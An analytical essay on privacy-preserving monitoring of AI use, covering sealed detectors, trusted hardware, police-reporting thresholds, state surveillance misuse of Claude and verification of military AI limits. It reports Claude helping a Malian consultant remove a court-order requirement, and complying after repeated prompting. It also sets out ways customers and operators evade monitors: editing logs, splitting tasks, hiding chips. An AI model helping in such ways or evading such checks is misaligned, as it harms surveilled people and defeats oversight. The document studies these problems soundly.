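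Anthropic tested Clio on about 20,000 artificial conversations with known topics, and the system identified the right topic 94% of the time. Clio also helped Anthropic find a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, where the pattern across accounts was more suspicious than any single conversation. But to investigate the network, Anthropic had to trace the group back to individual accounts, so the analysis was no longer purely aggregate. Anthropic also excluded accounts with zero-retention agreements from its analysis, so Clio could not settle the 2026 dispute.

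Clio's privacy depends on several layers of imperfect filtering, with no mathematical guarantee. A summary may contain a private detail that the later checks miss. The minimum group size also offers less protection if an attacker can send many conversations resembling a target's, because these may push the target's group past the threshold.

Differential privacy would give a firmer guarantee. It adds random noise to the results so that they barely depend on any one person. Formally, if D and D′ are two sets of conversations that differ only in what one person wrote, then for every possible result r,

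P(r | D) ≤ e^ε × P(r | D′),

where ε is a small number that sets the strength of the protection.

This guarantee protects attackers as much as other customers, so it limits what an analyst can learn about them. Let D contain an attack by one account and D′ contain innocent requests from the same account. The ratio of a result's probability under D to its probability under D′ is the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, and it can't exceed e^ε. With ε = 1, which is fairly strong protection, the limit is about 2.7. If one account in a million belongs to an attacker, no result from such a system can raise the probability that a given account is an attacker's above about 2.7 in a million.

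An error rate of 6% is acceptable for estimating what share of customers use a model for coding, but across a billion conversations it would put 60 million in the wrong group. Ten conversations about a weapon would be lost among them even if Clio did not discard small groups. Aggregate analysis is useful for noticing that a new kind of fraud has become popular, or that a filter is missing a whole subject. It cannot find one account among very many, which is what Anthropic wanted the 30-day logs for.

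Some corporate customers are uneasy even about aggregate figures. Tom's Hardware reports that both developers collect metadata from them. Anthropic describes its usage data as aggregated and anonymized, but customers complained that they could not tell exactly what the two developers were collecting.

### An alert describes a pattern

EFS and Private Safety Processing show that a provider can monitor use over time without its own staff reading conversations, or at least that large customers find the claim credible enough to buy. By November both companies were offering a good deal of both privacy and safety, though in June it had looked necessary to choose between them. The customer's own staff still read flagged conversations. This changes little for a bank, because banks have long monitored their employees for misconduct. But an employee who asked the model about a medical problem might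 have preferred that a stranger at Anthropic read the conversation, rather than someone at their own company.

None of this reveals the user's purpose. A consultant hired by the hospital group to test its defenses would set off the same alert as a thief, and the alert would be correct both times because the pattern it detects is really there.

The new systems are quite good at bringing the pattern to someone who can find out its purpose. The hospital group knows whether it hired a consultant. It can look up the contract, ask her manager, or call the employee whose password was in use at three in the morning. Anthropic's reviewers could not have done any of that with 30 days of logs. When the misuse comes from a rogue employee or an outsider with a stolen password, alerting the customer is arguably better for both detection and privacy.

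EFS works badly when the customer is the wrongdoer. Suppose a company that sells hacking services to criminals opens an account. As far as the published descriptions go, the Safety Case arrives in the company's own storage, where the people who planned the attack read it. They learn roughly what the software detected, and can change their methods and see whether the alerts stop. The additional monitoring would therefore mainly inform the attackers, although checks on single requests would still apply and Anthropic can choose its customers carefully.

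OpenAI's system does better here because OpenAI receives the category and severity and can act on them. But it must use about six bits of information, plus whatever it already knows about the account, to decide whether to cut off a customer. If the customer appeals and claims to be testing its clients' defenses, OpenAI sees only the records the customer chooses to share.

A dishonest customer that controls the storage could also delete or edit the logs before the software reads them. To help detect this, the provider could keep a commitment to each exchange, a 32-byte fingerprint with a random value mixed in so that nobody could identify a short prompt by guessing. The software could then check each stored conversation against its fingerprint and report any that were missing or altered. Fingerprints for a billion exchanges would need only 32 gigabytes. Neither company's announcement mentions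 such a check, though either may have one.

Even if providers keep complete logs, a customer can split its work between Anthropic, OpenAI and an open model on its own machines. Each provider's software would then have data on only part of the pattern, and conversations with the open model would never reach a reviewer.

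## Is automated private monitoring still surveillance?

Under the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in 2026, a hospital employee could use a chatbot for years while software read everything she wrote and nobody at the provider saw any of it. Whether this counts as surveillance depends on what makes surveillance harmful.

### Two accounts of the harm

On one account, the harm comes from people reading private content. Someone who learns about the employee's illness might gossip about it or hold it against her when she applies for a promotion. Software that finds and reports nothing does neither. The American judge Richard Posner took roughly this view in 2005, when he argued that computers sifting through intercepted communications protect privacy because they keep most of the material away from intelligence officers. If he is right, sealed automated checks remove most of the harm,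 and the rest comes from alerts and leaks.

On the other account, the harm is the power to search everyone's activity for whatever the controller chooses. The historian Quentin Skinner argued in 2013 that people lose some of their freedom when someone else can read their email at will, even if that person never does. Sealed checks leave much of this power in place because the controller still decides what the software looks for, even though it cannot see the text.

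Suppose the software returns a single yes-or-no answer for each account, indicating whether the user is trying to build a weapon. If the controller can replace it with software that looks for people organizing a strike, he can get a list of strike organizers without anyone reading a conversation. He can also combine answers to distinguish users from one another. Thirty questions over a month have 2³⁰, or about a billion, possible combinations of answers, which could in principle be enough to tell apart all the users of a very large service.

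Skinner is concerned with power that somebody can use at will. This suggests that monitoring is less like surveillance the harder it is for the controller to change what the software looks for without other people finding out and being able to stop it. Without this test, the second account can seem too broad, since almost any company that stores email can search it.

### The case for trusted hardware

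In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) argues that trusted execution environments could provide both privacy and oversight. Gloria Z considers sacrificing privacy for AI governance one of the worst ways such governance could fail, but thinks we may not have to choose between privacy and verification. The essay comes from a technical governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which does not necessarily share its views.

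The proposal is to control how a provider handles data instead of inspecting the data. Access controls, safety filters and an audit log would run inside the sealed environment on every request. If a filter flagged a conversation, a second sealed system with its own privacy rules would receive the text and decide what to do. An auditor would examine the software and the attestations but not the conversations.

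Companies already have commercial reasons to build much of this. A customer's app checks a private AI service's attestation before sending it anything, and an auditor would do much the same. Governments could therefore build on a product companies want to sell, which is easier than forcing them to install something they don't want.

Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is that nobody outside the manufacturer can properly audit the hardware. If a company publishes its source code and makes its builds reproducible, anyone can rebuild the program and compare fingerprints. Users cannot do this with a chip, so they have to trust its design, supply chain and manufacture.

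The chip's secret key is the hardest part to accept. The manufacturer installs and certifies it, and anyone who obtains such a key, or gets a false one certified, can produce a valid attestation for any program without the chip. A government with enough influence over a chip maker could presumably show users a valid attestation that a harmless detector was running while a different one read their conversations.

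Open chip designs, such as OpenTitan, would help, and some are already in commercial products. A law could also require manufacturers to show their designs to outside experts in confidence. That might satisfy a regulator, but ordinary users would have to trust the experts.

Even a chip that works correctly can give a misleading attestation if its measurement leaves something out. The security firm Trail of Bits heavily emphasized this problem in its audit of WhatsApp's private AI system. It can arise when settings change what a program does without changing its fingerprint. A detector's search list might be one of those settings, in which case the approved program could still be running but searching for something else.

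Operators can also evade the monitoring. An attestation describes one sealed environment, and the operator could start another on the same machine with no monitoring. Customers' apps would not send it any data, so this does little harm to their privacy, but it could defeat the regulator's monitoring. Gloria Z calculates that in a data center with 10,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, a hidden 1% of the chips would reach 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in the institute's proposed treaty, in about 100 days.

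Other critics worry less about the chips than about politics. They think that once every request has to pass a checkpoint, a government could end the privacy just by changing what the checkpoint does, and that the people who sincerely wanted private monitoring won't be able to stop the agencies that want to see more. Some of these critics also distrust the hardware because companies have used sealed chips for decades to enforce copy protection against the owners of the machines.

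This objection is a prediction about governments, so better chips cannot answer it. Its weight also depends on what sealed monitoring is compared with. Sealed monitoring lets the provider do less than Anthropic's 30-day logs did, since approved employees could open those, but it creates a new power if the alternative is a private service with no monitoring.

### Apple's plan to scan photos

The best-known precedent is Apple's August 2021 plan for iPhones to check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, Apple's online storage service. The phone would compute a fingerprint of each photo, designed so that a resized copy would still match, and compare it with fingerprints from child-protection organizations. Cryptography would hide the matches from Apple until an account had about 30 of them. Apple's reviewers could then look at low-resolution versions of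 the matching photos and report the account.

If the harm of surveillance comes from people seeing private content, this design was careful, because hardly anyone's innocent photos would have reached a reviewer.

Security researchers objected mainly that the system could be used to search for other things. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), Abelson, Anderson and colleagues argued that scanning on people's own devices creates serious risks for everyone and does not prevent surveillance. The phone has only a list of numbers and cannot check what the original images show. Anyone who controls the list can add a protest poster to it, and the program will search for that too. Anunay Kulshrestha and Jonathan Mayer, Princeton researchers who had built a similar system, gave the same warning.

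Apple said it would refuse any government demand to add other material. It would use a fingerprint only if at least two child-protection organizations under different governments had supplied it, and it would publish a fingerprint of the whole list so users could check that they all had the same one. These safeguards would have made it hard for one government to add an image on its own, or for anyone to target a single user. They would not have stopped two governments acting together, and Apple's promise to refuse would have offered little protection if a law required it to comply.

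Apple postponed the plan within a month and abandoned it in December 2022. In 2023, its director of user privacy, Erik Neuenschwander, wrote that scanning for one type of content could lead to bulk surveillance, which was essentially the critics' argument.

Changing the purpose of Apple's system would have been technically easy, although Apple never launched it, so nobody misused it. Changing the purpose of AI monitoring would be even easier. Apple's program could find only copies of particular images, whereas a language model can search for anything someone can describe. Changing its target from "attempts to make a pathogen" to "plans for a strike" might take one line of instructions.

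### Who checks the checker?

States have a version of this problem when they inspect each other's AI. In an appendix on who watches the watchers, Harack and colleagues consider a verifier that runs a secret test on another state's model inside a sealed facility. The verifier could use the test to learn whether the model recognizes a particular camouflage pattern, and so discover a weakness in the other state's military. The inspected state will therefore want to check the test, but then somebody has to check the program that does the checking, and so on without end.

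Harack and colleagues leave a full solution to others and suggest five partial remedies:

- Neutral states or institutions could examine more of the secret code than either side would show the other.
- Public programs could check the secret tests. A verifier could study these programs and learn to evade them, but this would take effort.
- Several parties could write private checking programs and compare the results.
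- Someone could swap parts of a secret test at random for open-source parts and see whether it still behaved as declared.
- The verifier could commit to its test before learning how others will check it. Each checking program would then work only once, because the verifier could prepare for it the next time.

With a chatbot, the detector takes the place of the secret test, and it searches the users. Users are in a weaker position than a state. Harack and colleagues assume that a state can always refuse a test it distrusts, but a user who distrusts a detector can only stop using the service.

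### When should an alert reach the police?

DW reports that on February 10, 2026, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five children and a teacher at a secondary school, and then herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

Two weeks after the attack, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, gave the company's account in a letter to Canada's AI minister. After the automated flag, human reviewers considered whether the user had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account in June 2025 but did not report it, because it had not found "credible and imminent planning". The attacker also used a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria for reporting users to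 the police, because a user planning violence may never mention the target, means and timing. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the account under the new criteria.

Thirty lawsuits filed in September allege that OpenAI's safety team recommended telling the police and that its public-relations side overruled them, as Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, denies that politics or public relations played any part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized for not alerting the police. British Columbia has also sued. Its attorney general complains that the company would not give the province the shooter's conversations, as Weichel (2026) reports in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*.

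According to OpenAI, the software had worked as intended and people had also read the conversations. They still had to judge what the user meant to do, and a sealed system would not have made that easier. An alert containing only "violence, high severity" would have given a police officer very little to act on, so somebody would still have had to open the conversation.

The decision to call the police can be written as a comparison. Let p be the probability that the user will attack and q the chance that a police visit would prevent it. B is the harm of an attack and C is the harm of a visit to someone harmless. Reporting the user is worthwhile if

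p × q × B > (1 − p) × C.

If q × B is 1,000 times C, the provider should report anyone whose probability of attacking is above about one in a thousand. Among users at that threshold, the police would visit roughly 1,000 harmless people for each attacker.

Much of the disagreement is about C. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026), a law professor at the University of Ottawa, warns that low standards could expose users to "police investigations or worse". He also expects such standards to spread to nearly everything people write, because email and text messages pass through technology companies too. The formula leaves out a further cost. If people expect a chatbot to report them, some will stop confiding in it, including some who could have been steered toward help.

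On the other side, Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that Tumbler Ridge shows the risk of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. He makes a good point about incentives, but a duty to report still needs a threshold, and someone has to apply it to ambiguous conversations.

Alerts can also go to people other than the police. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), if a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, the company may tell the parent about signs of acute distress without sharing the conversation. It was also planning to let adults name a trusted contact. For threats to others, it uses automated detection, then human review, then a deeper investigation of serious cases, and it notifies the police if the risk seems imminent and credible. Human review reduces privacy somewhat,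 but sending automated alerts straight to the police would be worse because, as OpenAI acknowledges, automated systems may miss "intent or nuance".

### Safeguards on the detector

A provider could publish its detection rules, which would help prevent monitoring for undeclared purposes because customers, journalists and courts could compare what the company does with what it promised. The public could also debate the threshold. In the Tumbler Ridge case, Canadian ministers had to ask OpenAI to explain its threshold in a meeting. *An AI Transparency Act for Canada* (Geist, September 2026) proposed requiring companies to publish their rules for escalating cases and yearly figures on government demands for user data.

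Canada's Bill C-34 would similarly make operators describe any procedures for reporting serious risks to the police and disclose how often they report them, according to the law firm McCarthy Tétrault. The bill was still before a parliamentary committee in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expected changes.

When a rule is published, the people it targets can also read it and stay just outside it. Keeping the rules secret doesn't fully solve this. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that a journalist found the Tumbler Ridge attacker had learned from ChatGPT how to get around its safeguards. A reasonable compromise is to publish the categories and the consequences of an alert, but not the exact patterns that trigger one. Users then need some other assurance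 that the secret patterns match the published categories.

Attestation provides some of that assurance by proving which detector is running, so the provider cannot quietly substitute another program. Gloria Z also recommends a public log of every release. If customers' apps accept only versions in the log, the provider cannot create a special version to spy on one person. The proof has to cover the model's instructions and any word lists as well as the program. Even then, it establishes only that everyone is subject to the same detector, which may be a bad one. If the detector is a language model, its fingerprint identifies the exact weights, but nobody can tell from the weights everything the model will flag.

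Narrow categories keep the search from gradually widening, or at least make any widening obvious. They work best for child sexual abuse material, which is illegal whatever the user's purpose. OpenAI reports such cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American clearing house that reviews the reports before passing them to the police. A category such as "planning violence" is harder to keep narrow. A novelist may describe the same plan as a murderer, so a detector broad enough to flag the murderer will probably flag the novelist too.

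An outside auditor could look for searches that the provider hasn't declared by reading the detector's code and instructions, then testing it on invented conversations about strikes, elections or religion. This should expose a crude abuse or a strong bias, but it is much less likely to expose a single hidden trigger. If 10,000 innocent test conversations produce no alert, the auditor can be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate for conversations like these is below about 3 in 10,000. She would still know almost nothing about how the detector responds to a particular name or phrase that she didn't test.

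All of these measures constrain the provider, but a government can order the provider to change them. Limits on legal compulsion are meant to prevent this. OpenAI's policy is to give governments user data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency that threatens death or serious injury. In the second half of 2025, it received 75 government requests for the content of users' conversations and disclosed data in 62 cases, covering 84 accounts. It also received ten emergency requests and disclosed data in one.

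These numbers are small compared with OpenAI's hundreds of millions of users, and a request about a named account is quite different from an order to search every account for a new pattern. But a company that already runs a detector on every user can no longer respond to such an order by saying it has no way to comply.

Constitutional law may stop some orders of this kind. In Canada, a law that authorizes a search must intrude on privacy no more than is reasonably necessary (Department of Justice Canada, *Bill C-34*, 2026). Legislatures can still expand what the police may obtain. In June, Canada's government cut short debate to pass Bill C-22, which covers police access to digital data, despite privacy objections (Global News, *Liberals dismiss ‘tinfoil hat’ privacy fears as lawful access bill passes*). A Senate committee amended the bill in November (MobileSyrup, *Senate committee makes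 amendments to lawful access bill*, 2026).

Sharing control of the detector would limit the controller's power more directly. A hospital group that holds its own decryption keys can refuse them to a program it hasn't approved, so a government cannot change the search by pressuring only the provider. Individual users have no security team to do this, but an independent body could hold a second key on their behalf and refuse to approve a detector that searched for anything outside the published categories. A court could still order both the provider and this body to cooperate, but the change would stay secret only if both kept silent.

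## Can use limits be checked when the user is a government or the developer?

A government that runs a model for its own purposes doesn't have to get past a provider and other key holders, as it would to search a commercial AI service for something new. This is largely why Ansari rated none of his 20 mechanisms adequate against such a government. It controls the machines and can classify whatever happens on them. The office that would investigate misuse may also answer to the same minister as the office under investigation. A developer has much the same control over a model it hasn't released, because it holds the weights and writes the logs that an outsider would want to read.

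These users also matter most to anyone who worries that AI will concentrate power. A criminal with a chatbot can do great damage, but a government also has a police force and access to the telephone network. Governments have been held back partly by their need for labor. Watching a population takes analysts, linguists and engineers, and some of them may refuse or talk to a journalist. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Chinese intelligence unit for religious affairs that has shrunk from many teams of analysts to a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The people it no longer needs presumably included some who might have objected.

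### State surveillance on a commercial service

Anthropic published these findings on September 10. The surveillance chapter covers operations that the company disrupted between January and July 2026. State agencies, their contractors and commercial spyware vendors ran these operations, none of which used Anthropic's most capable models.

A single subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build a platform called Lakana 360 for Mali's state intelligence service. It monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks, collecting call records, text messages and voice calls. It can recognize a person's voice after they change SIM cards and flag people who use encryption. Malian law requires a court order to disclose some of these records. At the subscriber's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes an intelligence dossier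 on any phone number.

That request is unusually good evidence of purpose, because an engineer building a lawful system has no reason to remove the court order requirement. Police in many countries intercept calls lawfully, and most of the code would look the same in a lawful system and an unlawful one. Anthropic could see the request because the engineer who made it was using Claude to write the software.

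Anthropic banned the account, which stopped the consultant's design work on Claude. The platform runs on local models in Mali, so the ban did not affect it.

Anthropic learned even more about the purpose of a cluster of Chinese accounts, which it linked to three operations for "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. In one, a municipal cyber police unit used Claude to query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. In another, a local state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI, which included a prompt for Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state. The bureau also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver.

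The third operation involved a police academy student. Claude refused to produce a weekly stability report, but after further prompting it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which could mean stopping them from filing petitions, summoning them for coercive questioning, or watching their movements. Anthropic admits that its safeguards were uneven, and that in one of the three operations Claude complied over many sessions without intervention.

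A user's choice of targets can also help identify who they work with. In one case, a Chinese-speaking user with no Arabic had Claude draft and translate messages to people in Syria who might have access to Uyghur armed units, hoping to recruit them as informants. The user chose people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. Anthropic points out that only someone working with China's domestic security services could use those relatives as leverage. But it has only low confidence in its conclusion that the user was a contractor rather than a state agency acting directly.

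Anthropic's investigators put together evidence of this kind from many requests. They looked at the roles that users assigned to Claude, the official templates and vocabulary in the documents, and how well the targets matched a government's known priorities. Two of the Chinese operations shared an exit point on a commercial VPN. One user mentioned being an information security officer for the Chinese state. For a commercial vendor that profiled social media users in Iran and the Gulf, the investigators could also compare what they saw with a leaked sales brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had written about in 2023.

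The Iranian cases were harder for Claude to recognize as they happened. Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two units that it associates with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. Claude had refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but it had helped with much of the surveillance software, including a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool while harvesting people's identities. Another Iranian user broke a malware project into pieces that each looked like ordinary web development. Claude refused nine out of ten of this user's openly malicious requests but was less likely to refuse the disguised pieces.

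### What the detection depended on

The September cases are the best evidence so far that monitoring use can expose state repression. They also show that monitoring involves access to users' content. Anthropic found the Malian consultant because its staff could examine his conversations and code, including the parts that looked like routine engineering. If the same work had gone through a system that alerts only the customer, any warning about the intelligence service might have gone to the service itself.

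Investigators who can identify a security officer using Claude to profile dissidents could use the same access to identify the dissidents, some of whom presumably use Claude too. The dissidents depend for protection on Anthropic's choice of what to look for and on whatever stops a government from changing that choice.

The cases Anthropic found also probably overrepresent careless users. An agency that states its role in its prompts is easier to catch than one that doesn't, and an agency with its own machines can avoid Anthropic's monitoring by running an open-source model on them. In *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (Sabin, 2026), Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says the company has seen banned or frustrated users move to open-source models. Klein thinks AI has made state surveillance cheaper and more efficient without really changing whom governments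 target.

Researchers at the Citizen Lab, a Canadian group that studies digital threats to civil society, responded in October. *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression* (Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen, 2026) calls on AI companies to help curb cross-border repression. According to the anoni.net community's summary, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), the researchers value Anthropic's operational detail because earlier warnings had few concrete cases to support them. They also caution that this detail reflects what one company could detect over a short period and does not show that the reconnaissance led to physical attacks.

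For detection, they propose looking for a combination of activities instead of relying on obvious keywords: monitoring social media, locating people, profiling their vulnerabilities and inferring their politics. This is sensible and would have caught several of the September cases. It would also flag some human rights investigators, who follow a militia's officers online, work out where they are and record whom they support. It is harder to find an innocent reason for profiling people's vulnerabilities.

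Pundyk and colleagues also want companies to warn the targets and preserve evidence. Google and Apple already notify their own users about state-backed attacks. An AI company often can't, because the person in the dossier may never have had an account. Pundyk and colleagues therefore suggest warning whole communities in languages their members understand. Preserving evidence conflicts more directly with privacy. A provider that deletes conversations after 30 days, or never holds them, will have little to give a court that takes up a case three years later. As of November 8, the anoni.net community had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI.

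### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The surveillance chapter includes no American agency. In its work for the US military, Anthropic had no way of looking for one.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and since March 2025 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, has used special models called Claude Gov. The terms for Claude Gov were looser than those for ordinary customers. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

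In the fall of 2025, the Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. On January 9, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include the "any lawful use" provision. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its services without restrictions.

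Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company. Hegseth made the formal designation on March 3.

Both sides had a serious argument. Hegseth said the Department had other vendors who would never hold "any veto power" over it, and it does seem odd for a private company to decide what an elected government's army may do. Anthropic replied that it had never objected to particular operations and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, it argued that AI changes what is possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If so, a rule that allows all lawful uses would also allow uses that lawmakers have not yet thought to forbid. Platformer, a technology newsletter, makes a similar point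 and notes that three unions had already sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security over alleged AI monitoring of social media.

Courts have disagreed about how the government treated Anthropic. On August 27 the California court ruled that the ban and the designation were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism, but said the Department is free to choose its vendor. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate exclusion under a 2018 procurement law, finding "ample support" for the Department's view of the risk, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. The request was still pending on November 20,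 when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably take the case.

OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours of the February deadline. The encyclopedia article *Anthropic–United States Department of Defense dispute* describes this as a rushed deal without the constraints Anthropic had sought. OpenAI accepted use for all lawful purposes, but its announcement at the time said the agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, in terms that refer to existing law and Department policy. Much of the disagreement is about whether a limit that refers to existing law adds anything to that law.

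### What a developer can see on a classified network

Anthropic could not have known whether the Department was keeping to the two limits. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California finds that the company has no direct view of how the Department uses its model, and calls the limits "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic cannot enforce technologically. Claude Gov includes a monitor that records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

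The Department at first justified the designation partly by claiming that Anthropic kept backdoor access to models inside national security systems. By August it had backed away from this claim, and both sides accepted that Anthropic had no such access. Anthropic had no way to check the two promises over which it had risked its government business and much more.

OpenAI said in February that it would be able to check whether its use limits were being followed, because its models would run only in the cloud, behind safety filters it operates, and OpenAI staff with security clearances would be involved. If this works as described, OpenAI will see more than Anthropic could. But cleared staff who notice something wrong cannot publish it the way Anthropic published the cases from Mali and China. They can tell only a few other cleared people, many of whom work for the customer.

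Better technology could close part of the gap. A sealed chip on a classified network could sign a statement that the agreed model and monitor were running, and release only that statement and, say, a monthly count of high risk scores. The Department might object even to the count, since a jump could reveal that it was preparing an operation. An inspector with the right clearance could instead read the scores without anything leaving the network.

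Even with a complete record of prompts, a checker might not be able to tell whether the Department had broken either limit. Suppose an analyst gives the model 10,000 intercepted messages and asks it to rank the senders by how hostile they seem. Anthropic's terms permit this as foreign intelligence if the senders live in Tehran but may forbid it as surveillance if they live in Ohio, and the messages may not show where they live. Because the limit is on "mass" surveillance, the checker also has to add up what many analysts did over many months.

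The limit on weapons depends on what happens after the model answers. When a model identifies a vehicle in an image as a missile launcher, this is ordinary decision support if an officer studies the image and then decides whether to fire, but autonomous warfare if the answer goes straight to a weapon. The prompt and the answer can be the same in both cases, so a checker would also need the weapon system's records, and would have to know whether the officer really made a decision or just pressed a button.

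### The developer's own use

A developer doesn't need a contract to use its own models, and outsiders may not know which models it has. Its staff may work for months before a release with a more capable system than any customer can buy. They may also have a version without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. Someone in control of such a model could use it to break into a competitor's network, plan a campaign against a regulator, or give the next model a hidden loyalty.

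Very few people could tell if a developer broke the use limits on its own model. Safety staff can usually read internal logs, but the executives they report to may decide who keeps that access. A cloud company that rents out the chips can measure power and traffic, which show how much computing is happening but little about its purpose. Customers can't see any of this, and governments rely mostly on what the developer reports.

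The logs would record which accounts used which model, how heavily, and what they asked. The same kind of evidence exposed the Malian consultant. But as with training records, activity that looks malicious may be part of an approved experiment, and the people who could tell an auditor whether it is are company employees.

She would also need to know that the logs were complete. A published commitment to each day's logs would expose later edits, but not a conversation that the developer never logged. To catch this, she could compare the logged work with the total capacity of the chips, as verifiers would do for training runs, but the comparison has to be extremely precise. Suppose she can account for 99% of what 100,000 chips did in a day. If each of the other 1,000 chips produces 1,000 tokens a second, together they produce

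1,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 ≈ 8.6 × 10¹⁰ tokens a day.

About 85 billion tokens is enough for 1.7 million dossiers of 50,000 tokens each. An error of 1% in checking a limit on use could hide a surveillance program covering a small country, though the same error would matter little in checking a limit on training compute.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is one of the few laws that mention developers' internal use of their own models. The largest developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their frontier models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The developers carry out the assessments and write the summaries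 themselves, and the Act gives outsiders no right to read the logs of internal use.

The act also focuses on very large accidents and attacks. It defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage to property. A company that secretly used a model to profile its critics would fall far below this threshold. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government.

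The EU's AI Act has similar gaps. Its duties for general-purpose models mostly begin when a developer puts a model on the market, and it exempts research, testing and development before then. It also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. These gaps leave the users who are hardest to monitor with the fewest legal duties to allow monitoring.

### Can a military show compliance and reveal nothing else?

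Harack and colleagues propose that militaries could show they are following agreed rules on AI without revealing anything else. For example, a program that both sides had examined might run inside a sealed facility, compare a military data center's inference transcripts with its inference plan, and release only the word "compliant" or "noncompliant".

If the question never changes and the answer is always "compliant", the other side learns almost nothing it didn't already expect from the treaty. The secrecy depends on keeping the question fixed, which gives each state another reason to insist on checking the other's tests.

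This should work best for rules that a program can check from what happens inside the building, such as which models are running there or whether any request came from a nuclear command system. It suits two rival states fairly well, since each has something to offer the other and can withdraw if the proofs stop. Citizens who want to know whether their own government is watching them lack this bargaining power. They depend on courts, legislatures and inspectors, which belong to the same state and may have to accept its claims of secrecy.

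Harack and colleagues are much more doubtful about verifying limits on AI in weapons. Data centers are easier to monitor because they are large, stay in one place and use a lot of electricity. A drone can run a small model on its own chip, and an army may have a hundred thousand such drones in storage.

An inspector might find little to distinguish an autonomous weapon from one under human control, as one of Anthropic's weapons cases shows. A group of Russia-based freelancers used Claude to write software for a swarm of attack drones, which is how Anthropic learned about the design. A small language model on board was to decide when to attack, observe or return, and the system could select a target, including a person, and order the detonation without human involvement. A drone that waits for a soldier's approval could have the same camera, chip and explosive, and nearly the same code. Even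 if an inspector confirmed that the approval step was there, the drone's owner could remove it with a software update after the inspection.

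## What can stand in for proof of purpose?

Governments had to regulate dangerous things with innocent uses long before language models existed. Chlorine purifies drinking water, but armies used it as a weapon in the First World War. A treaty banning it would close waterworks, and ignoring it would leave out a chemical weapon. The negotiators therefore wrote purpose into the law but had inspectors check something other than purpose.

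### Chemicals, germs and plutonium

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, treats a toxic chemical as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical weapons. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes", according to the text published by the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). An inspector can find out which chemicals are in a factory's tanks, and how much of each, even though she can't see what the owner intends.

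According to the UK Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026), the government collects information from about 350 organizations a year and sends declarations to the OPCW. The UK may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals on the strictest of the convention's three lists, which includes nerve and blister agents. Plants making most other organic chemicals are open to inspection if they produce more than 200 tonnes a year, or 30 tonnes if the chemical contains phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, which are common in chemical weapons.

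OPCW inspectors visit some of the declared sites and occasionally take samples. China had received 710 inspections by March 2025, according to its Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The UK received five in 2025, three of them at ordinary chemical producers. About 70 such UK producers declared themselves each year from 2021 to 2025, and inspectors visited them 16 times in total. At that rate, an average producer would be visited about once every 22 years.

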